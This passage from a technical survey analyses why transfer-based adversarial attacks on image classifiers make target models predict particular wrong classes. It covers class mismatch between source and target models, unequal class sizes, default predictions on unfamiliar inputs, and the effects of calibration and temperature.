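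The features that models share can also be robust. Awad and colleagues found that attacks transferred best between adversarially trained models, and attribute this to the more meaningful features these models share. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites an argument from 2023 that non-robust features help only models trained on labelled data. If so, CLIP and ordinary classifiers should share few of them. Yet the perturbations that Xu and colleagues computed on CLIP made many separately trained classifiers predict the intended class. These perturbations were unusually large, so they may have changed robust features as well.

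### Source models with few classes

An attacker who doesn't know the target model's classes has to guess which classes to train a source model on. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, tested how much the guess matters. They collected about two million images from Flickr and Google and trained source models with 2, 14 or 25 classes. Ten of the 25 classes were not among the target models' classes. For each combination of source models, they trained a generator that turns random noise into perturbations that can be added to any image.

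The table shows the average drop in accuracy for the target models, which were three standard ImageNet classifiers. In the last column, the source models were also ImageNet classifiers, with the same classes and training data as the target models.

| Source models | 2 classes | 14 classes | 25 classes | 1,000 shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.6% | 40.3% | 53.9% | 57.8% |
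| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, two VGGs | – | 54.7% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, two ResNets | – | 61.0% | 58.1% | 71.9% |

Attacks generally transferred better from source models trained on more classes, with one exception in the bottom row. With 25 classes, the attack already achieved most of the transfer seen when the source and target models shared classes and data. However, each class had about 1,000 training images, so models with more classes also learned from more images. Training the 2-class and 25-class models on the same total number of images could separate the effects of class count and image count.

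Jalwana and colleagues also tested the reverse direction, using ImageNet classifiers to attack their own models. Accuracy fell by an average of 31% for models with two classes, 38% for 14 classes and 50% for 25 classes. They conclude that two-class models are inherently more robust, but the way they measured the drop may explain much of the difference. Before the attack, their two-class models were about 92% accurate and their 25-class models about 82%. If an attack made a model predict the same class for every image in a balanced test, accuracy would fall by 42 points, to 50%, with two classes and by 78 points, to 4%, with 25. If the test was balanced and the reported drops are in percentage points, the two-class models lost about three quarters of those 42 points and the 25-class models just under two thirds of the 78.

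Jalwana and colleagues report only accuracy, so their study does not show which wrong classes the models predicted. They also trained and tested the perturbations on images of only six classes, including tanks, gorillas and koalas, so even a full count of the predictions would have covered a small part of the confusion matrix. A direct test of the label set would train two target models on the same images, except that the second model's training set and class list would omit one class that is often predicted wrongly, such as "jigsaw puzzle". If the second model predicted another single class in its place, the missing class would have been one of several on which errors could concentrate. If the errors spread across many classes instead, the concentration would have depended on the missing class.

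### Models with no class in common

Clean images can show which of a target model's classes is closest to a class it doesn't have. Inkawhich and colleagues submitted clean images of each source class to the target model and recorded its predictions in a correspondence matrix. Each row shows how the model's predictions for one unfamiliar class are distributed across the classes it does have. Building the matrix takes a limited number of queries to the target model, so this is not a pure transfer attack, although an attacker could guess many of the entries.

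Researchers grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, then trained the source models on 15 and the target models on the other 15. In an easier test, the two sets contained related classes, such as house cats and big cats, or lizards and snakes. In a harder one, all the dogs were in the source set and all the cats and vehicles were in the target set. The strongest correspondences between source and target classes were mostly intuitive. For example, target models tended to label lizards as snakes, and those without an insect class tended to label insects as spiders.

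The pattern hardly changed between a ResNet, a DenseNet and a VGG network trained on the same classes. This is good evidence that the class a model treats as closest depends more on the data than on the architecture, at least for clean images.

The table gives results from the easier test, averaged over six target models, when Inkawhich and colleagues steered images towards a corresponding source class. The attack operated on the source models' intermediate features. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of errors in which the target model predicted the intended class.

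| Source class used | Intended class on target | Error rate | Intended class predicted | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | either dog class | 75.4% | 69.2% | 92% |
| Small vehicle | large vehicle | 75.8% | 65.3% | 86% |
| Lizard | snake | 69.8% | 56.5% | 81% |
| House cat | big cat | 74.1% | 54.1% | 73% |
| Insect | beetle | 68.0% | 32.0% | 47% |
| Mustelids | monkey | 63.4% | 13.7% | 22% |
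| Spider | beetle | 45.9% | 5.7% | 12% |
| Boat | large vehicle | 59.9% | 2.1% | 4% |

Under the attack based on small vehicles, the target models labelled nearly two thirds of all images "large vehicle". None of the images showed a large vehicle, and the source models had no such class. The attack based on boats was also intended to produce "large vehicle", but only 2.1% of predictions were that class, even though the target models misclassified 60% of the images. A strong correspondence on clean images is therefore not enough to predict the wrong class under attack. The perturbation may not add the features that make a clean boat look like a large vehicle.

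The success rate also depended on the true class. The attack aimed at "snake" succeeded on 84% of monkey images but only 32% of clothing images. In the harder test, where the two lists had less in common, the highest success rate was 44.8%, for making classifiers label trains as large vehicles.

Inkawhich and colleagues then used ImageNet models to attack classifiers for Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. Pushing images towards "mountain tent" made the target models predict "campsite" for 59.5% of them. Pushing images towards "daisy" made the models misclassify 81.4% of them, but only 13.1% as "florist shop". The models therefore assigned more than two thirds of the images to other wrong classes, which the success rates alone don't identify.

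These results support part of the label-set explanation. When the target model lacks the source model's class, it can often predict a related class in error, but this depends on the pair of classes. The researchers suspect that attacks succeed reliably only when the two classes correspond strongly, but they did not test this with weakly related pairs.

### Unequal class sizes

Most of the datasets discussed so far have about the same number of training images in each class, but many datasets used in practice do not. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* tested unequal class sizes in three two-class tasks: bikes versus motorbikes, cats versus dogs, and men versus women. The researchers trained 72 models, one for every combination of the three tasks, three architectures, two image sources and four class ratios.

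| Ratio | Training images, smaller class | Training images, larger class |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 40/60 | 2,334 | 3,500 |
| 30/70 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| 20/80 | 875 | 3,500 |

The smaller class was always bikes, cats or men. The test sets stayed balanced, and each set of adversarial images contained equal numbers from both classes. The researchers describe the effect of the class ratio in detail for one attack, designed for transfer, on the men-and-women task. When the target model's ratio was 20/80, attacks on images of the smaller class succeeded regardless of the source model's ratio, but it was extremely difficult to make the target model label an image of the larger class as the smaller one. This difference shrank as the target model's classes became more equal. On cats and dogs, images of the smaller class also needed less perturbation.

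The study reports success rates, not the share of predictions in each class, but in a two-class task one can infer the second from the first. Every successful attack on an image of the smaller class is a prediction of the larger class. If attacks succeed on a share $s_1$ of the smaller class's images and $s_2$ of the larger class's, then the larger class receives this share of all predictions on a balanced set:

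$$\frac{s_1 + (1 - s_2)}{2}$$

With made-up rates of 90% and 30%, the larger class would receive 80% of the predictions. The finding therefore implies that the attack shifts predictions towards the class with more training images. Some of the imbalance may exist before the attack, since a model trained on few images of men may already mislabel more men than women. The least accurate models had F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 0.82 at a ratio of 20/80.

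The design also leaves the cause uncertain. Removing images from one class makes that class rarer, but it also gives the model fewer examples to learn from. A model trained on 875 varied photographs of men may recognise unusual photographs of men less well even if it does not favour "woman". Training another model on 875 images of each class would help to separate the two effects, because the classes would be equally common but both would have few examples.

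*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* cautions that its conclusions may not extend to tasks with more classes. In a ten-class task, for example, a classifier could assign an image of a rare class to a similar class that is also rare. Class sizes also can't explain every collapse of predictions onto one class. CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images in each class, yet a universal pattern made a classifier label almost all CIFAR-10 images "frog".

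### Changing only the class frequencies

No experiment described here isolates how class frequencies affect which wrong classes the target model predicts in a task with many classes. Such an experiment would change only how often each class occurs in the target model's training data, and keep the target model's architecture, the source model, the attack and the test images fixed.

On CIFAR-10, for example, researchers could train ten target models, each with 5,000 images of a different class and 1,000 of every other class. An eleventh target model would be trained on 1,400 images per class, for the same total of 14,000. They would then use one source model, trained on balanced data, to compute a set of adversarial images and test all eleven target models on it. Repeating each training run several times would show how much the predictions vary by chance.

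If class frequencies in the training data determine which wrong class a model predicts, the most common wrong prediction should be "frog" in the model trained on extra frogs and "ship" in the one trained on extra ships. If shared features determine it, most wrong predictions should be the same as in the balanced model. Extra images might also matter only when the common class resembles the true one, so that adding trucks causes more cars to be misclassified as trucks, but not more cats.

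The predictions on clean images would show how much of any change occurs without an attack. To separate the effect of a class's frequency from that of its number of distinct examples, the researchers could also train models on 1,000 images of every class but repeat the images of one class five times. That class would then appear more often in training without any new photographs being added.

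## Explanations from default predictions and calibration

A target model might also predict one class more often because it defaults to a fixed answer when an image contains little that it recognises. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found similar behaviour in many networks, whose outputs often approach one constant answer as the inputs move further from the training data. This answer is usually close to the best one a model could give without using the input.

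### The best constant answer

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, one can derive this answer directly. Suppose that a share $\pi_k$ of the training images belongs to class $k$, and that a model gives every image the same probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$. Its average loss is

$$-\sum_k \pi_k \log p_k = -\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k + \sum_k \pi_k \log \frac{\pi_k}{p_k}$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model's answer. The second is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $p_k = \pi_k$ for every class. The best constant answer is therefore the list of class frequencies in the training data.

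If 80% of the training images show dogs and 20% show cats, the best constant answer is 80% dog and 20% cat. The table compares it with two other constant answers, using natural logarithms.

| Probability of dog | Probability of cat | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.500 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.929 |

A model that defaulted to the first answer would label every image "dog", with at most 80% confidence. This fits the experiments with unequal class sizes, in which attacks shifted predictions towards the larger class.

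### When the classes are balanced

If all classes are equally common, the best constant prediction gives each the same probability, such as 10% in CIFAR-10. A uniform prediction has no top class, so the theory doesn't predict which class an unrecognised image would receive. In practice, a network's logits are almost never exactly equal, so the small differences between them decide the label.

To see when this would cause a collapse, split each logit into a constant part and a part that depends on the image:

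$$z_j(x) = b_j + s_j(x)$$

Suppose the constant for "frog" is 0.05 higher than the constants for the other nine classes. If the image-dependent part vanishes, softmax gives "frog" 10.5% and each other class 9.9%. The classifier then labels every image "frog", even though the probabilities are almost uniform.

The collapse would be weaker if some of the image-dependent part remained. For the next table, we assume that the ten values $s_j(x)$ are independent and normally distributed.

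| Standard deviation of the image-dependent part | Share of images labelled "frog" |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 34% |
| 0.01 | over 99% |

A default answer causes a severe collapse only if the evidence from the image shrinks well below the leftover bias. If the evidence shrinks less, the predicted labels spread across the classes, even though the probabilities may still be close to uniform.

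### What the experiments measured

Kang and colleagues tested their hypothesis on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. For each, they trained networks on one kind of input and evaluated them on others. For example, they tested CIFAR-10 models on corrupted photographs, and models trained on 200 ImageNet classes on sketches and artistic renditions. They trained other models on product photographs and tested them on clip art, or tested models on new subclasses of the classes used in training. The networks included ResNets, a VGG-style network and a transformer for text.

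To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. Their score is the average probability that this classifier gives to the correct answer, so it is 0.5 for indistinguishable sets and 1 for sets that are perfectly easy to separate. They measured the distance between a model's probabilities $p(x)$ and the best constant answer as

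$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_k p_k(x_i)\log\frac{p_k(x_i)}{\pi_k}$$

The distance tended to fall as the score rose. This held for cross-entropy and for two other losses, although the researchers also found exceptions.

With balanced classes, $D$ in bits equals $\log_2 m$ minus the average entropy of the model's probabilities. A small $D$ therefore means only that the model is unsure about each image. Kang and colleagues did not count how often their ordinary classifiers ranked each class first, so their results don't show whether the predicted labels were mostly one class or spread across several.

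The researchers acknowledge a simpler explanation for balanced classifiers, which is that all the logits may shrink towards zero, and this would also make the probabilities uniform. They tested this with models that predict a number and a variance. The best constant answer for such a model has a large variance, and the predicted variance did rise on unfamiliar inputs, so the outputs were not just shrinking. A classifier trained on the 80/20 data would offer another test, because shrinking logits would move its predictions towards 50/50 rather than 80/20.

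### How the image's influence fades

Kang and colleagues then looked for a cause inside a four-layer MNIST network and a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. A layer multiplies its input representation by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. As the researchers rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs, the product of weights and representation shrank in the later layers. The biases stayed the same, so they had more influence on the output.

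The researchers trace the shrinking to the network's weights. Each trained weight matrix responds strongly to only a few directions, and the representations of training images lie mostly along them. More of an unfamiliar image's representation lies outside these directions, so less of it reaches the next layer. When they set the image's contribution at a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant answer. They found the same trends in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

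Their mathematical analysis suggests where a leftover bias could come from. It covers an idealised network with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a single bias in the last layer. Training makes this bias proportional to the sum of the labels of the examples closest to the decision boundary. If six of these examples belonged to class +1 and four to class −1, the bias would favour +1, even if the full training set were balanced. A classifier could therefore default to one class because of its hardest training examples. This is only a possible explanation for real networks, which have biases in many layers.

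### Adversarial images are an exception

Kang and colleagues report that adversarial images did not follow the pattern. They attacked an MNIST classifier with FGSM and found that the attacked digits were less familiar than ordinary test digits, as measured by their score, but had outputs further from the best constant answer and larger representations throughout the network. They suggest that the attack aligns an image more closely with the network's weights, which would make its representations larger.

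The MNIST matrix from Wei and colleagues, discussed earlier, suggests the opposite. The probabilities for their attacked zeros had an average entropy of 2.97 bits, only about 0.35 bits from a uniform prediction. A completely confident prediction would be 3.32 bits away. Both studies used FGSM, so the outcome probably depends on the network or the size of the perturbation. Even in this matrix, the labels don't look like a single default, because the most common wrong digit depended on the true one.

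Neither result describes a transfer attack, where the attacker fits the perturbation to the source model's weights. That perturbation aligns with the target model's weights only to the extent that the two models share features. If they share many, the target model should respond strongly to the perturbation and move away from its default prediction, but with few shared features, the perturbation may act more like noise and the image could have less influence on the prediction.

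An unfamiliar image can also contain something the model recognises. Kang and colleagues found an example in models that estimate age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved the outputs towards the constant answer, but scattered noise moved them away from it and raised the predicted ages. They suspect that the models treated uneven texture as wrinkles.

The "brain coral" labels under universal perturbations are easier to explain this way than as a default prediction, because VGG-16 also classified the pattern alone as "brain coral". A default prediction should also have become more common under random noise, but "brain coral" did not.

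### Are small perturbations far from the data?

A person can still easily see the object in a photograph after a change of 16 levels out of 255. Sketching an object or heavily rotating a digit changes much more of the visible content. We can't tell from the familiarity score alone whether attacked photographs belong in the same category as sketches and rotated digits, because a simple classifier might separate two sets of images by a faint pattern that hardly affects the target model. Kang and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model will perform badly.

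The wrong classes that models predict are better evidence of whether they fall back on a default. Most of the transferred errors that Ozbulak and colleagues counted went to classes near the top of the target model's ranking, so default predictions are an unlikely explanation for those errors. They seem more likely in detectors of generated images, some of which gave the same answer whenever the input was pure noise.

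A classifier with an option to abstain would make a default easier to see. Kang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models to predict a reward for each possible answer: 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. With ten balanced classes, the average reward for naming any one class is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

The best constant answer therefore gives −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so a model that falls back on this answer will abstain. The model abstained more often as the researchers added noise to the photographs. An ordinary classifier with the same option almost never abstained, since abstaining was never the correct label in its training data.

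The researchers did not test these models on transferred adversarial images, but doing so would be simple. Frequent abstention would suggest that the attack had removed features the model recognises. If the model instead predicted a wrong class with a high expected reward, the perturbation would probably have added features of that class. The new model would have to resemble the original target closely, because changing the loss could also change how the attack transfers.

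### Calibration and temperature

A model that is unsure can still give every image the same label by using a default answer. Calibration describes how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated classifier is right on 90% of the images to which it gives 90% confidence.

Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, use the standard measure, the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into $B$ bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

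$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. If 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 90% but are right 80% of the time, and the other 400 have a confidence of 60% and are right 60% of the time, the error is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$.

Good calibration doesn't prevent a collapse. If a model labels every image in a balanced ten-class test "frog" with a confidence of 10%, it is right 10% of the time, so its calibration error is zero. Nor does poor calibration imply one. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, designed perturbations that change a model's confidence but not its labels. In the worst case, the model is completely confident whenever it is wrong and has the lowest possible confidence, $1/m$, whenever it is right. With accuracy $q$, the calibration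 error is then

$$q\Big(1 - \frac{1}{m}\Big) + (1 - q) = 1 - \frac{q}{m}$$

A model that is 90% accurate on 100 classes could therefore have a calibration error of 0.991 even though its predicted labels, and so its confusion matrix, stayed the same.

The most common way to recalibrate a trained model is temperature scaling, which divides all its logits by the same positive number $T$ before softmax:

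$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. For an image with logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, the table compares doubling the temperature with adding 0.6 to the second logit.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 1$ | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 | class 1 |
| $T = 2$ | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.21 | class 1 |
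| $T = 1$, second logit raised by 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.10 | class 2 |

Temperature scaling divides all of an image's logits by the same positive number, so the top class stays the same at every temperature. Once the attacker has made the images, a single temperature on the target model can't change the success rate, the dominance ratio or any other measure based on top classes, so it can't cause or undo a collapse.

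Adding a constant to one class's logit can change which class is predicted. For example, adding 0.6 to the logit for class 2 makes class 2 the prediction for every image on which it was less than 0.6 below the highest logit. If attacked images often have several logits close together, a small constant could shift many of their predictions to one class. Recalibration methods that fit a separate constant for each class can therefore change how predictions are spread across classes, unlike a single temperature.

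### Decisions that use the probabilities

Temperature does matter when a system acts on probabilities rather than on the top class. Hartnett and colleagues studied classifiers that choose the answer with the lowest expected penalty. They randomly divided the ImageNet classes into 100 "sensitive" and 900 "insensitive" ones. The penalty was 200 for labelling a sensitive object as insensitive, 5 for the reverse, and 1 or 2 for errors within a group.

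For simplicity, we can treat each group as a single class and let $p$ be the probability that the object is sensitive. The answer "sensitive" has the lower expected loss if $5(1-p) < 200p$, which means $p$ is above 2.4%. If the logit for "sensitive" is 4 below the logit for "insensitive", $p$ is 1.8% at a temperature of 1 and the system answers "insensitive". At a temperature of 1.124, $p$ rises to 2.8% and the answer changes to "sensitive".

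Hartnett and colleagues found that temperature when they recalibrated an adversarially trained ResNeXt-101. It reduced the calibration error from 0.055 to 0.016 on the clean images used to fit it. They then attacked the model directly, using ten-step PGD with a limit of 16/255. The table gives the model's accuracy under this attack, which was always based on the uncalibrated model.

| Images | Top class, before and after | Lowest cost, before | Lowest cost, after |
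|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Targeted attack, random intended class | 57.0% | 41.4% | 34.2% |
| Attack designed to raise the expected cost | 60.1% | 49.2% | 37.6% |

Recalibration necessarily left the accuracy of the top class unchanged, but it lowered the accuracy of cost-based decisions by 4 to 12 percentage points. More cautious "sensitive" answers could explain much of this drop, since on clean images the average cost fell slightly even though errors increased. Hartnett and colleagues did not count the answers by class, so it is unclear how much these decisions concentrated on particular classes. They also submitted the attacked images to two other networks, but recalibrated only the ResNeXt-101.

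### Temperature in the attacker's loss

An attacker can change the temperature in the source model's loss. This changes the images sent to the target model, which can change the labels it predicts.

Under untargeted cross-entropy, the attack pushes each wrong class up in proportion to its probability. In the earlier photograph of a cat, with logits of 3 for dog and 1 for frog, the ratio between these two weights is

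$$\frac{p_{\text{dog}}}{p_{\text{frog}}} = e^{(3-1)/T}$$

The ratio is about 7 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 5, it falls to 1.5, so "frog" receives about two-thirds as much weight as "dog". At 0.2, it rises to about 22,000, and "frog" has almost no effect on the attack, as with the margin loss. Temperature can therefore influence which wrong class an attack reaches, even if the attack uses only the sign of the gradient.

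In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) observed that images near a decision boundary often have similar probabilities for several classes, which leaves ordinary PGD without a clear direction. Their Temperature-PGD attack uses low temperatures to exaggerate the differences between these probabilities, which gives it a clear direction.

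They attacked four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models directly. On the model with the most even probabilities, a temperature of 0.02 reduced accuracy from 60.7% under ordinary PGD to 50.4%. Accuracy fell by 24.9 percentage points on deer and 16.9 on cats, but only 3.6 on horses. On the model with the most extreme probabilities, the best temperature lowered overall accuracy by 0.3 points.

These figures show which true classes had images misclassified. For 1,000 test images of cats, Tian and colleagues also counted how often a model trained with the TRADES method predicted each class. For the last row, they replaced the background of each photograph with white before attacking it.

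| Predicted class | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, white background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 710 | 262 | 403 |
| Dog | 88 | 254 | 136 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 | 116 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 | 80 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 | 72 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 | 38 |
| Airplane | 18 | 34 | 76 |
| Truck | 14 | 33 | 50 |
| Car | 4 | 16 | 22 |
| Ship | 6 | 14 | 7 |

The attack increased the number of errors from 290 to 738 but barely changed how they were distributed across the wrong classes. The effective number of wrong classes was 6.4 for the clean images and 6.3 for the attacked ones. Wrong predictions of "dog" made up 30% of the errors before the attack and 34% under it. The study has no comparable figures for ordinary PGD, so it can't show whether the lower temperature moved errors from one wrong class to another.

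The white backgrounds roughly halved the number of cats labelled as dogs and more than doubled the number labelled as airplanes. The wrong class therefore depended on what was in the photograph, which is evidence against a fixed default in this model. The researchers also retrained a model without any dogs. With that model, the attack failed on 119 of 200 cat images that the first model had labelled as dogs when attacked, so at most 81 were assigned to another wrong class.

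It is not yet known whether Temperature-PGD changes the spread on a separate target model. In the same study, an ordinary transfer attack from a normally trained network had little effect on these robust models. The TRADES model's accuracy on cats fell from 71.0% on clean images to 68.0% under this attack.

### Overconfident source models

Very confident models can make an attack fail for another reason, which Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied in text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. To attack a text classifier, an attacker replaces words or characters and checks how the model's probabilities change. If the model stays almost 100% confident, the probabilities hardly change and the attacker can't tell which replacements help.

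In one experiment, a word-replacement attack reduced a film-review classifier's accuracy from 89.0% to 20.4%. After the researchers lowered the model's temperature to make it extremely confident, the same attack reduced its accuracy only to 59.3%. The model looked about three times as robust, although the temperature change had not altered its label for any given text. When the attacker recalibrated a copy of the model, searched for adversarial texts on the copy and submitted them to the overconfident model, accuracy fell back to 20.5%.

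Training can also cause overconfidence. One adversarial training method produced models that were over 99.9% confident on average, and their accuracy under the same attack was 61.1%. When the attacker recalibrated the models, their accuracy fell to 23.1%.

In a pure transfer attack, overconfidence in the target model can't disrupt the search for adversarial examples, because the attacker never searches on that model. Overconfidence in the source model could still make the search fail on some images, leaving them close to their clean versions, so the target model would mostly classify them correctly. If the source model is especially confident about trucks, attacks on trucks may fail more often, and the classes that trucks usually turn into will receive fewer images. We can't tell how large this effect is from Raina and colleagues' study, because they report accuracy rather than predicted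 classes and their main example has only two classes. The effect may also be smaller or larger for images, because image attacks follow gradients instead of trying out words.

### A higher temperature for targeted attacks

*Logit Margin Matters* provides direct evidence that the temperature on the source model changes what a target model predicts. In its targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, ordinary cross-entropy soon stopped increasing the intended class's logit lead over the other classes. With two classes and a lead of 10, the other class has a probability of 0.005%, so the loss is close to zero and the attack can barely reduce it further. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 5 raises that probability to 12%, and the attack keeps increasing the lead.

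The table shows how often the target model predicted the intended class after 300 steps. Only the temperature in the attacker's loss changes from row to row.

| Temperature | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | VGG-16 to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 42.7% | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 77.8% | 12.2% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 11.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 72.3% | 10.7% | 11.3% |

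Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 made DenseNet-121 predict the intended class for an extra 35% of the images. The vanishing gradient can't fully explain this, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. The temperature also changes the gradient's direction. At a low temperature, the attack mostly raises the logit of the intended class relative to that of its closest competitor, while at a very high temperature it does little except raise the logit of the intended class.

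The success rate also depends on the intended class. In another test, the researchers targeted the class that the source model had ranked second for each image. With 1,000 images, DenseNet-121 predicted the intended class 81.2% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 92.0% at a temperature of 5. The temperature made less difference here, probably because DenseNet-121 was already close to predicting that class.

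These attacks use different intended classes for different images, so a higher temperature makes the target model follow the attacker's choice of classes more closely. The effect of temperature on the overall spread of errors therefore depends on the attacker's objective. A higher temperature would tend to spread the target model's errors if the attacker spread the intended classes evenly, but it would strengthen the collapse if every image had the same intended class.

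### Calibration of CLIP models

Training data can affect calibration, which is another way it might influence the classes a model predicts. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 84 CLIP models, 44 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and 127 other ImageNet classifiers. They found that CLIP's calibration depends on the source and amount of its training data, whereas earlier work had described CLIP as well calibrated. Models trained on the WIT dataset often differed in calibration from those trained on the LAION dataset, and the CLIP models trained on an 80-million-image subset of LAION were less well calibrated than standard classifiers.

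Tu and colleagues then fitted a temperature for each model on half of the ImageNet validation images. After this correction, the CLIP models were better calibrated than the others, even on sketches, renditions and other unusual images. Much of their miscalibration therefore came from the scale of their logits, which one number per model could correct.

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence without changing its top class. In the study by Huang and colleagues, a CLIP model labelled 87.6% of attacked CIFAR-10 images "ship", and temperature scaling would not change any of those labels. Tu and colleagues used no adversarial images, so their results don't show how well calibrated CLIP models are under attack.

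The temperature of a CLIP source model could affect the adversarial images it produces, because changing the temperature changes how much weight a cross-entropy loss gives each wrong class, even when the ranking of the classes stays the same. Comparing source models trained on different data would therefore require recalibrating them first or using a loss that doesn't depend on the temperature. Otherwise, a difference in the target model's predictions might come from the scale of the source models' logits instead of the features they learned.

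### Recounting the classes after recalibration

A single temperature can't change which class a model predicts, so an experiment on the target model should adjust each class separately. Researchers would save the model's logits for clean and attacked images, then use the clean ones to fit a constant for each class, so that each class's average probability matches its true frequency. They would add these constants to the logits of the attacked images and count the predicted classes again.

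If the target model classified 40% of attacked images as "frog" before the correction and 12% after it, a bias it already had on clean images would explain most of the excess. If the figure stayed near 40%, the cause would have to be something the attack adds or removes. The constants must come from clean images because a universal perturbation can add nearly the same amount to the "frog" logit of every attacked image. Constants fitted to attacked images would then cancel the attack's own effect and make it look like a bias of the model.

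Clean photographs might not reveal a default that appears only when the model recognises very little, so the researchers could also test blank images, heavy noise and strongly blurred photographs. If the model labelled all of these "frog" with nearly uniform probabilities, and did the same for the attacked images, a default would be a plausible explanation. But if "frog" led by several logits on the attacked images, a leftover bias of a few hundredths could not explain that lead.
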